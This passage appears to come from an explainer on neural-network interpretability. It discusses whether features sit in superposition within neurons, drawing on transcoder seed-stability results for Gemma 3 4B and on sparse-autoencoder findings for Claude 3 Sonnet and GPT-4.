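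Larger models fit her view better. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 were stable, meaning that they appeared in both transcoders of a pair. The layer's neurons have 20,480 sides, counting positive and negative separately. Strong superposition should have produced many more stable features, although rare ones may have had too little training data to become stable. About 10,500 of the stable features matched a neuron, but the other 11,500 did not, so the neurons do not account for everything the transcoders reliably found.

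If Linsefors is right, the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 at least addressed a real problem, because they were applied to the residual stream, where features have to overlap. It would also make sense that 82 percent of the Sonnet features in Anthropic's sample matched no single neuron, since several neurons and attention heads can contribute to one direction. But the original dispute was about neurons, and there she sides with Cammarata. Many researchers have not accepted this view. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from the same month, still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread, though it notes that they do not by themselves prove superposition. The next cases to examine are those like "red" in Gemma 3. If later layers use the combination of three mixed neurons as a single unit, some superposition remains in the neurons, but if they use each neuron separately, the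 "red" feature exists only in the transcoder.
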